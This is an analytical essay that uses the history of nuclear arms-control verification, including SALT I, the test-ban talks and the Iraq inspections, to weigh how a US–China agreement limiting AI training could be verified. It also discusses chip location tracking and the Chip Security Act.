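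These missiles were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what American agencies had forecast a year earlier. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the agencies' joint estimate of June 1961, and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives their September revision.

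| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| Air Force dissent, June 1961 | At least 120 | About 550 |
| Army and Navy dissent, June 1961 | No more than a few | 100–200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

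Censors have removed most of the passages about sources from the published September estimate. Historians give much of the credit for the estimate to the Corona reconnaissance satellites, which first returned film in August 1960. The military writer John D. Gresham adds that the agencies also used intelligence from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet spy for the West. By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

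Emery-Xu and colleagues put the real totals at 40 American missiles and four Soviet ones, so the "missile gap" was in America's favour. The United States still had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, which means it built over 95 percent of that force after learning that it was ahead. In a speech on "Mutual Deterrence" (McNamara, 1967), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara listed 1,000 Minuteman ICBM launchers, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

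According to Gresham, the Air Force's Strategic Air Command had been pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and the lower estimate probably made that request easier to refuse, though it didn't stop the build-up.

Washington's discovery that the Soviet ICBM force was small reassured American analysts, but it gave Moscow, the weaker side, a reason to look for a quick way to catch up. The September estimate credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles of this type to Cuba, from where they could reach the United States. Kreps counts the resulting crisis as a product of uncertainty, but American analysts had by then known for about a year how small the Soviet ICBM force was.

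### Why the Americans kept building

One explanation is that missiles take years to build, so planners in 1961 were preparing for the Soviet force of 1965. The September estimate still assumed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers, and it judged that the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. At the faster rate, the forecast of 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963 would grow to between 375 and 425 by mid-1965. That would justify an American force much larger than 40 missiles, but it would not easily justify more than 1,000 ICBMs in addition to the submarines and bombers.

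Even perfect satellites would have left part of this doubt in place, because they can't show decisions that haven't been made. According to the September estimate, there was a good chance that Soviet leaders hadn't yet made a definite decision about their later forces. An earlier *National Intelligence Estimate* had predicted that Soviet plans after 1961 would depend substantially on what the United States actually built.

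Domestic politics also pushed the numbers up. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960, and the Air Force, which would operate the new ICBMs, consistently gave the higher estimates of the Soviet threat. Similar pressure affected missile defence later in the decade. According to a State Department historical account, McNamara told President Lyndon Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. If the build-up came mainly from such pressures, better information about the Soviet Union could have had only a limited effect.

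McNamara's own explanation was that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". The United States had to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. By his figures, 400 one-megaton weapons would kill more than a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, while American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. McNamara believed that the Soviet Union was not seeking the ability to disarm the United States with a first strike, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because he would keep the American deterrent whatever the Soviets intended. A planner who reasons this way will cut very little after learning that a rival is less threatening than feared.

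McNamara also described action and reaction in the same speech. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) quotes his warning that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviets would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. He then announced a limited defence, officially against China. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) calls the speech "deeply conflicted".

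In another part of the speech, he said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about *planned* Soviet forces. This is good evidence for the second premise because it comes from the man who ran the build-up, but blaming poor information conveniently excused a decision his own department had made. It also supports only a narrower claim, because by late 1961 the Americans had a fair idea of what forces the Soviet Union had, and their remaining worry was what it would do next.

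### SALT I and the satellites

Eleven years later, satellites helped make two arms agreements possible. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed them in May 1972, and together they are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two missile-defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers for five years and capped launchers on submarines.

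Neither agreement provided for inspectors on the ground. Each country relied on its national technical means, the satellites, sensors and other instruments it could use to watch its rival without the rival's cooperation. Both promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately conceal what the other needed to see. They also set up a joint commission where either could raise doubts about compliance.

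The negotiators had chosen limits that could be checked with satellite photos. A missile silo takes many months to dig and can't be moved, so analysts could count silos in the photos. They couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, and the Interim Agreement didn't limit that number. Both countries went on to fit more warheads to their missiles.

The satellites alone can't explain the agreement, because the United States had been using them for more than a decade. Several other things had changed since 1961:

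- **Rough parity.** The freeze left the United States with 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The American lead in bombers and warheads offset the difference. A freeze in 1961 would have locked the Soviet Union into hopeless inferiority.
- **Smaller returns from a lead.** Each country could now destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so another hundred missiles would have changed little.
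- **A low cost of stopping.** The United States had finished its planned ICBM force by 1967 and had no programme to add more launchers.
- **Satellites on both sides.** The Soviet Union began operating its own in 1962, so each government could check the other.

Both governments were also worried about the cost of a race in missile defences. With a single case, nobody can say how much each change contributed. The satellites were probably necessary for this agreement, since the Soviet Union had long refused intrusive inspection, but they helped restrain the race only once the two countries had terms they could both accept. Until then, satellite photographs mainly helped American officers choose targets and plan their own forces.

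### Close models, unequal chips

American and Chinese AI could look like a close race or a lopsided one, depending on what inspectors measured. A count of chips would show the United States far ahead, while joint tests of the best models might show almost no gap. The reasoning of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the chip count would tend to calm the Americans and the model tests would alarm them. The chip count might not calm China, which could take more risks, as the participants did when they fell behind.

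Openness about progress is fairly safe if AI is mainly a contest over adoption, as Paul Scharre thinks, because a few weeks' lead in models then decides little. But if leaders believe that the first superintelligence will settle everything, telling them that a rival is only weeks behind could be disastrous. The danger would also grow if the remaining steps became clearer, as they did with the atomic bomb. Governments that share test results safely today might not be able to do so near the end of a race.

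Evidence of compliance is less likely to backfire in this way. If a system reported only whether each training run stayed within an agreed limit, a leader would know that the rival was holding back but not how close it was. Such a system would also reduce the uncertainty about future forces that troubled American planners in 1961. A photograph shows what a rival has now, but if both sides expect a limit to last for five years and can check it, planners can also estimate some of what the rival will have later. They would still have to guess about anything the agreement didn't cover, such as algorithms under a limit on compute, as they did about warheads under SALT I.

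## What inspection gives away

The third premise of the argument for verification tools is that they would remove enough doubt, with drawbacks both sides would accept. Expense is a minor drawback compared with what inspection could reveal. Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how to sabotage the building or copy the work inside it, so a government might refuse inspection even if it intended to keep every promise.

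### Enough for one side and safe for the other

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled this problem with two states, one that could arm in secret and one that watches it. In each round:

1. The watching state either takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers peaceful terms.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the terms.
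3. If it accepts, it can still invest secretly in arming, which costs something and may fail.
4. The watching state receives a signal that may expose the investment. The signal is more reliable if the other state has opened up.

Accepting inspections can also help the other side in a later conflict, because its inspectors may have found targets, recruited spies or seen how weak the host's forces are.

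Monitoring under an arms agreement must be good enough that secret arming isn't worth trying, but it must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If satellites and spies can deter secret arming on their own, as they did for missile silos under SALT I, no state has to open its sites to inspectors. Otherwise, there may be no level of openness that meets both requirements.

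The range of openness that two states can agree on may be narrow, as an invented example shows. Let openness run from 0 percent (satellites and spies only) to 100 percent (inspectors can go anywhere at any time). Suppose the chance of timely detection rises steadily from 20 percent at no openness to 100 percent at full openness, and the agreement needs a chance of at least 80 percent. Openness must then be at least 75 percent. Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth 3 to the inspecting state, while quitting and racing with what it has learned is worth 1 at no openness, rising steadily to 3.5 at full openness. Quitting is then the better choice above 80 percent openness, so the two sides can agree only on a level between 75 and 80 percent.

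Without this trade-off, an agreement is always possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, however tempting it is to cheat. If monitoring is perfect, the watching state sees any arming at once and responds just as it would have without an agreement. A state that cheats therefore gains no military advantage from having signed, and both sides save the cost of an arms race until one of them cheats.

That would be a strong theoretical case for verification tools, but it assumes that arming only uses up resources. Training AI models also earns money and speeds up research, so the leading country may lose more by stopping than it would save through an agreement. Coe and Vaynman say that their model leaves out agreements that sacrifice valuable civilian activity.

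### Iraq, the empty cupboard and the missile factory

Their clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of his Special Security Office. These were plausible places to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in the palaces and the Special Security Office guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

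In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If China refused to let inspectors into a military data centre, officials in Washington could easily draw the same conclusion.

Britain had a similar worry between the world wars. Its navy feared inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers never agreed to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. They did limit large warships, because these took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and newspapers could follow the work.

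In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify limits on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. American officials later realised they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories. In a second round of talks, they proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor at its exit. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the intermediate-range missiles.

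By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races in these three settings make up almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Cause and effect are also unclear in the missile case. While American negotiators were narrowing the inspections, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspectors mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Leaders who already want an agreement may judge its risks more leniently, so the change in political will could have come first.

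### Silos, fermenters and data centres

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors are likely to come across.

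| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: missiles in silos | Inspection is risky but often unnecessary: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Close inspection is necessary but tolerable: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones |

In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets had become larger and stood on well-known launch pads. These changes helped make SALT I possible, along with the satellites that photographed the rockets.

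Biotechnology moved in the opposite direction as its civilian uses multiplied. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Biotechnology is the only technology in the dead zone with an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing inspection system.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone too. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, and governments will fear that such access would expose many other systems. They suggest that states might do better to restrict how countries use AI than which systems they have. But a state would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

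Their forecast fits software in weapons better than it fits large data centres. If a rule covered every large training run, whatever its purpose, inspectors would have to tell training from inference rather than military from civilian work. This is a difficult engineering problem, but researchers have begun to work on it. Integration is harder to avoid, because the same cluster might serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the army in a single week. Governments could reduce the overlap by moving large training runs to buildings used for nothing else. AI training would then look more like nuclear technology, where countries have accepted close inspection of isolated plants. Governments would lose some flexibility in using their chips, and inspectors would still learn a great deal about the training.

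### A duty to declare large training runs

The most detailed application to AI comes from Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagined an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to slow down. The agreement would only give each government warning of what the other was about to build.

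Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both countries would compare some of those records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access to a site if the figures didn't match. To check that a training run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were, what data moved between them and what the training program was doing.

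The same facts would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national-security work. A long series of simple reports could reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments, and outage records could show how reliable a country's computers were.

Daley's main argument is that better analysis can make agreement harder. An AI system that spots a suspicious training run could also combine the compliance data with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when the next model was due. It could do so years later with stored data, so a government deciding what to share has to consider the tools its rival will have by then as well as those it has today. This can lead to a loop:

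1. A government fears what its rival could infer, so it shares less.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that it is complying.
3. Sceptics in the rival's capital point to the doubt and demand more access.
4. The demand for access increases the original fear.

In the invented example, suppose better analysis makes detection rise faster, so that 60 percent openness gives an 80 percent chance of detection. That alone should make an agreement easier. But suppose the same analysis also raises the value of quitting at full openness from 3.5 to 5. Openness is then safe only up to 50 percent, which is less than the 60 percent needed for detection. The narrow range from 75 to 80 percent has disappeared, even though the monitoring is better.

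Better analysis does not always have this effect. If the value of quitting had risen only to 4, openness would have been safe up to about 67 percent, a slightly wider range than before. Rivals can also infer a good deal without an agreement, since satellites can already find large data centres and companies announce many of their models. Only the additional information that monitoring reveals counts against an agreement. Daley does not measure how much it would add, so the loop is a plausible danger but not an established one.

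Inspections would probably burden the United States and China differently. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favoured inspections during the Cold War partly because its society was already more open than the Soviet Union's. Today, American companies have more chips and probably more training methods worth stealing, while the Chinese government keeps more about its country secret. Each country could reasonably believe that it would lose more from inspections than the other would.

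Daley also assumes that both governments want warning more than they want secrecy. A leader who expected a short lead to bring a lasting monopoly would not want to warn a rival.

### Answers that reveal almost nothing else

One reply to this objection, suggested by the missile-factory sensor, is that inspectors may not need to see a secret to check a fact about it. Zero-knowledge proofs let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data centre might use one to prove that a run stayed below a limit without disclosing the model or its training data. Engineers are also developing recomputation systems that would examine private files in a sealed room and release only a verdict.

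Limiting an inspection's output to a short verdict protects very well against theft of the model. If 1,000 sites each gave one yes-or-no answer a day, they would release at most 365,000 bits a year. A one-terabyte model contains about 8 trillion bits, so copying it through those answers would take about 22 million years.

The answers could still reveal a site's habits. If a site reported each day whether it was training, a rival would soon know its schedule. Monthly reports would hide more of the schedule, but a violation could go unreported for up to a month. It might be better to ask whether the site had broken the limit, because sites that kept to it would give the same answer every day.

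Daley uses the term "filterability" for the general requirement that the inspected side be able to check for itself what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore what they shouldn't have seen. According to Daley, recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a complete system could withstand a hostile state. It is also unclear whether confidential computing could.

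Filters work best at sites that inspectors already know about. To find an undeclared cluster, inspectors may have to enter a building whose owner says it contains no AI chips, because a cryptographic proof from known chips can't show what is inside. If the building is on a military base, they will see other things on the way. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with this problem by closely monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice on the grounds that Iran could not safely have accepted more. An AI agreement that exempted military sites would leave a more serious gap if those sites could hold large training clusters.

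A neutral inspectorate could see everything and report only whether each side was complying. But both governments would have to believe that it was impartial and free of the rival's spies, and the inspections in Iraq are a discouraging precedent.

### Location checks in American chips

A device that transmits only one harmless fact is still useless if the inspected side thinks it may be doing something else. The United States and China have argued over whether Nvidia's chips do something else, even without a treaty.

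American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking restricted AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025. The original bill would have required exported chips to be able to verify their location. One method is to time a chip's reply to a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that demonstrations of this method have used Nvidia H100s.

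China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a system or control it. The regulator cited American calls for chip tracking and claims by American experts that the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they had no "kill switches" either and never should, because hackers could find and use them.

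Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because Beijing could not fully inspect the chips without destroying them and had to take the word of a company subject to American law. This reversed the usual problem of verification, since the maker of the monitoring equipment had to prove that it was not cheating.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored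 the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing.

Lawmakers have since loosened the bill. The first version gave the government 180 days to require location checks, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March 2026 allowed a year and accepted alternatives such as periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, noted that "periodic" visits need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before an audit.

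The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December, and Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote within days (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026)). The text includes language from the Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

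### One device, two meanings

Supporters in Washington see a location check as a form of assurance. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues it would let American companies export more chips, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad bans and large-scale smuggling. The group also says the checks would protect privacy and not enable government surveillance.

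Beijing sees the same chip as a foreign-made part that answers outside messages from inside a Chinese data centre. Even if the chip reports only its location, a rival could use a list of such locations to plan sabotage. If the maker can update the chip's software remotely, China also has to consider what a future update might do. Such a mechanism can therefore put off Chinese buyers, even if it makes Americans more willing to sell the chip.

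Security may have been only part of the reason for China's complaint, because the government also wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and a warning about American ones encourages that. The dispute is also imperfect evidence of how Beijing would treat verification under an agreement. The Chip Security Act would enforce an American restriction that China never accepted and give China no information in return, whereas an agreement would apply to American data centres too.

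The dispute could still make an agreement harder to reach. A complete count of chips in China would have to include the smuggled ones, so China would have to tell the United States, which prosecutes smugglers, where those chips are. If China left out 450,000 chips about as powerful as H100s, it would be omitting more than 20 times as many as a hidden run of 10^27 operations over two years would need. Negotiators might have to offer an amnesty for old purchases and promise that nobody would use treaty data to enforce export controls.

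### Building the equipment together

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that rivals should not wait for political trust before working on verification, which must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong writes that Beijing can't separate a testing system built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them, and that safety pledges outsiders can't check do little to reassure Washington. This is one scholar's opinion, but it shows that some Chinese experts object to who controls the tools and not to verification itself.

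Cold War rivals found ways to share that control. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, the country being flown over could inspect the aircraft beforehand to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits. They consider verification one of the more suitable areas for joint AI safety research, but warn that a partner could plant a backdoor in anything the two sides build together.

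Publishing a device's design would let both sides look for flaws in it, but would not confirm that a particular device matched the design. One way to check is to dismantle a random sample. Suppose the United States supplied 20 monitoring devices and China chose ten at random to take apart. If the Americans had tampered with two, and taking a device apart always revealed tampering, the chance of missing both would be (10/20) × (9/19), or about 24 percent. If they had tampered with five, the chance of missing all five would be less than 2 percent.

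Dissection does not always reveal tampering. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuits and is not visible to ordinary optical inspection. Simple parts are therefore safer than complex ones. The network taps in Naci Cankaya's proposal, for instance, could be passive optical splitters, which contain no electronics. Each side would process the copied traffic on its own computers, so neither would have to trust the other's chips.

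Joint testing can also produce shared evidence about what the equipment can do. Daley's example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its work took two decades, even with established arms control institutions to support it. Daley thinks that an AI version would need short, revisable rounds of testing and that each country could start on its own or through unofficial exercises. Some of the results would have to stay secret, because a full account of what the equipment misses would also show countries how to cheat.

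## Arms treaties with and without working verification

Amodo, one of the firms building equipment to check AI agreements, credits verification technology with "extraordinary international coordination" on nuclear weapons. If that is right, ready-to-use verification tools might do as much for AI. But rivals have sometimes limited their weapons without inspectors, and they have also let treaties lapse despite having well-tested inspection methods.

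### What a handful of cases can prove

One case of rivals holding back without ready verification tools would show that the tools are not always necessary for restraint, and another of rivals racing despite having them would show that they are not always sufficient. But most supporters of verification claim only that the tools improve the odds of restraint, and a handful of cases can't show by how much.

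The sample is also biased. For example, *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. Researchers who start from agreements will miss cases in which negotiators gave up because they had no way to check compliance. Negotiators also prefer to limit things they can already count, as they did with missile silos in SALT I, and governments spend more on inspection methods when they want a treaty. Verification tools and restraint will therefore often appear together even where the tools had little effect. The order of events within each case is better evidence of the tools' effect than a count of cases where both appear.

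### The experts' conference of 1958

The best-documented case is the nuclear test ban, which scientists and diplomats discussed for almost four decades. Weapons designers need test explosions before they can rely on a new type of warhead, so a ban would slow the arms race. Instruments can detect distant explosions in the air, but a small explosion deep underground is hard to tell from an earthquake.

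In July and August 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference from the CIA's files, recalled that the Soviet scientists made detection look easy while the Western ones stressed the difficulties. To identify underground explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT), the Western scientists wanted about 650 stations and the Soviet scientists 100. They settled on a five-kiloton standard and a network of 160 to 170 land stations, each with about 30 specialists, and about ten ships. The network would identify at least 90 percent of seismic events of that size. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of up to 100 unidentified events a year.

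The Soviet delegates also made a political concession by agreeing that aircraft could collect radioactive debris over Soviet territory, as long as the planes were Soviet and foreigners came along only as observers. President Eisenhower then announced that the United States was ready to negotiate a suspension of tests on the basis of the experts' report.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of US–Soviet cooperation, the moratorium held for nearly three years, across two American presidencies. Nobody had built the control network. Each side could detect large explosions in the air with its own instruments, so the moratorium did not depend entirely on trust, but neither could rule out small underground tests. The Soviet Union prepared a large series of tests during the moratorium and resumed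 testing on 1 September 1961, with little warning.

### Project Vela

By then the scientific agreement had broken down. American underground tests in October 1958 had produced weaker signals than the experts expected. American physicists also realised that a violator could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. By 1963 they estimated that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of 200 or more, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the negotiations.

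Diplomats disagreed about who would run the stations. In *DEADLOCK AT GENEVA*, a February 1959 press report from Papers Past, Soviet delegates asked how they would know that international staff weren't covering up American or British cheating. Allan Krass's 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) traced such disputes to a basic difference between the American view that promises to disarm were worthless without controls and the Soviet view that inspection without disarmament was close to espionage.

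The United States tried to solve the technical part of the problem with Project Vela, a large research programme on detecting nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists discussed related experiments with their Western colleagues in May 1960, but their government cancelled its share of the research after a summit in Paris collapsed over an American spy plane. The Americans wanted the experiments to include small nuclear explosions, some of them decoupled (set off in large underground cavities to muffle the seismic signal). Jacobson and Stein suspected that the Soviet scientists did not want experiments that might show the planned network could not detect some explosions.

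Moscow also feared that the United States would use the explosions to develop weapons. In July 1960 the Americans offered to take the devices from a pool of outdated bombs, whose insides all three countries could examine. The Soviet delegate called this a step forward but refused to contribute any bombs. The Americans would not open theirs alone, so they postponed the explosions. The two sides needed some trust in each other just to test how well verification would work, even though verification was meant to replace that trust.

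Vela made progress anyway. Results published in 1962 suggested that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes resembling explosions than American scientists had assumed, and the United States lowered the number of inspections it wanted.

### Three inspections or seven

In December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy and offered two or three on-site inspections a year. Kennedy was "exhilarated" because both sides now accepted the principle of inspection. The United States had once asked for 20 inspections a year and was now asking for eight to ten. In February 1963 it lowered its request to seven. By then the Soviets were offering to allow three automatic seismic stations on their territory and the United States wanted seven, and neither side moved further on inspections or stations.

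William Foster, the chief American negotiator, pointed out that a country would have to save one or two inspections for the end of the year to keep deterring a violator. With a quota of three, that could leave only one for most of the year.

Suppose seismographs record 100 unexplained events in a year, five of which are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test, three inspections have a 14 percent chance of finding at least one and seven have a 31 percent chance. If other intelligence first narrows the list to 20 events, including all five tests, the chances rise to 60 percent for three inspections and 92 percent for seven. Narrowing the list could therefore matter more than raising the number of inspections from three to seven.

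The assumption that inspectors would always recognise a test was also far too generous. In March 1963, the two governments were arguing over the number of inspections, although no one had shown that an inspection would work. American scientists told Congress that month that inspections had some chance of identifying an underground explosion, but they couldn't say how large that chance was. They had never held a field exercise because they did not think their techniques were advanced enough.

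Officials looking at the same evidence chose different numbers of inspections. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was reportedly willing to accept six, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought five would be enough. As Daley points out, both governments' numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

Domestic politics limited both leaders. Khrushchev later said he had believed the Americans would accept three inspections, and that opposition at home and from China made a further concession impossible. In Washington, Senator Joseph Clark's staff counted at most 57 votes for the American proposal, at least ten short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. After the bitter hearings on the later, more limited treaty, Wiesner wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a complete ban with any number of inspections.

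### A ban on what instruments could detect

In May 1963, Senator Thomas Dodd, a critic of the American proposal, suggested banning only tests that contaminated the atmosphere or the oceans. The United States could already detect such tests without inspecting Soviet territory. Thirty-three other senators joined him. On 5 August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

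The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is some of the best evidence that working verification makes agreements possible. The governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which they could detect from outside, but still allowed underground tests, which they could not reliably detect. But the partial ban also answered public fears about radioactive fallout and let weapons laboratories carry on their work. The limits of verification helped decide where the arms race would continue, and the United States conducted most of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after signing the treaty.

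### How governments decide what is adequate

Verification is adequate when a government decides to accept the remaining doubt about compliance. Political scientist Nancy Gallagher's *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) concludes that governments agree on verification when the most important people at home and abroad want the treaty and expect the burden of checking it to be tolerable. Opponents can exploit the real difficulties of verification to block the treaty.

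The model of a fearful leader shows why the same instruments can satisfy one person and not another. Rearranging its formula gives the detection rate *d* needed by a leader with trust *t* in the rival, when mutual restraint is worth *R*:

*d* ≥ 1 − *t*(*R* − 1).

Suppose that four officials all put the chance of the rival's restraint at 30 percent and differ only in how much they value the treaty:

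| Value of mutual restraint (*R*) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 3 | 0.4 |
| 2.1 | 0.67 |
| 1, no better than mutual racing | 1 |

The official in the last row would honestly say that only perfect verification is good enough. Raising the detection rate from 0.7 to 0.95 would not change that answer.

An episode at the end of the period Gallagher studied supports this explanation. The Reagan administration announced that a complete test ban was not an American priority, even if it could be satisfactorily verified. It also raised the verification standard for arms treaties in general. In the 1970s, American officials had asked for "adequate" verification. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration instead demanded "effective" verification, by which it meant more on-site inspection.

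Technical objections can still be correct, whoever raises them. Decoupling was a real possibility, and supporters of a ban had their own reasons to play it down. Gallagher was not a neutral observer of later events either, having run the Clinton administration's task force on the test ban treaty and worked to win support for ratification (UMD Right Now, 2025). But the SIPRI study similarly found that governments are more likely to interpret evidence in light of existing relations than to change those relations because of it.

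### Joint experiments and the treaty of 1996

Scientists kept improving the tools for verifying a test ban after negotiations stopped in 1980. In the Group of Scientific Experts, set up by the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1976, seismologists from East and West designed a worldwide system for exchanging data. They tested it in three large exercises, in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

A separate dispute concerned the size of underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to keep them below 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Much of the argument was about geology, because seismic waves travel better through the rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada. A Soviet explosion there therefore looks bigger on distant seismographs than a Nevada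 explosion of the same size.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. American technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the Soviet device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Scientists could compare this result with seismic measurements of the same explosion. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping later agreements. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December.

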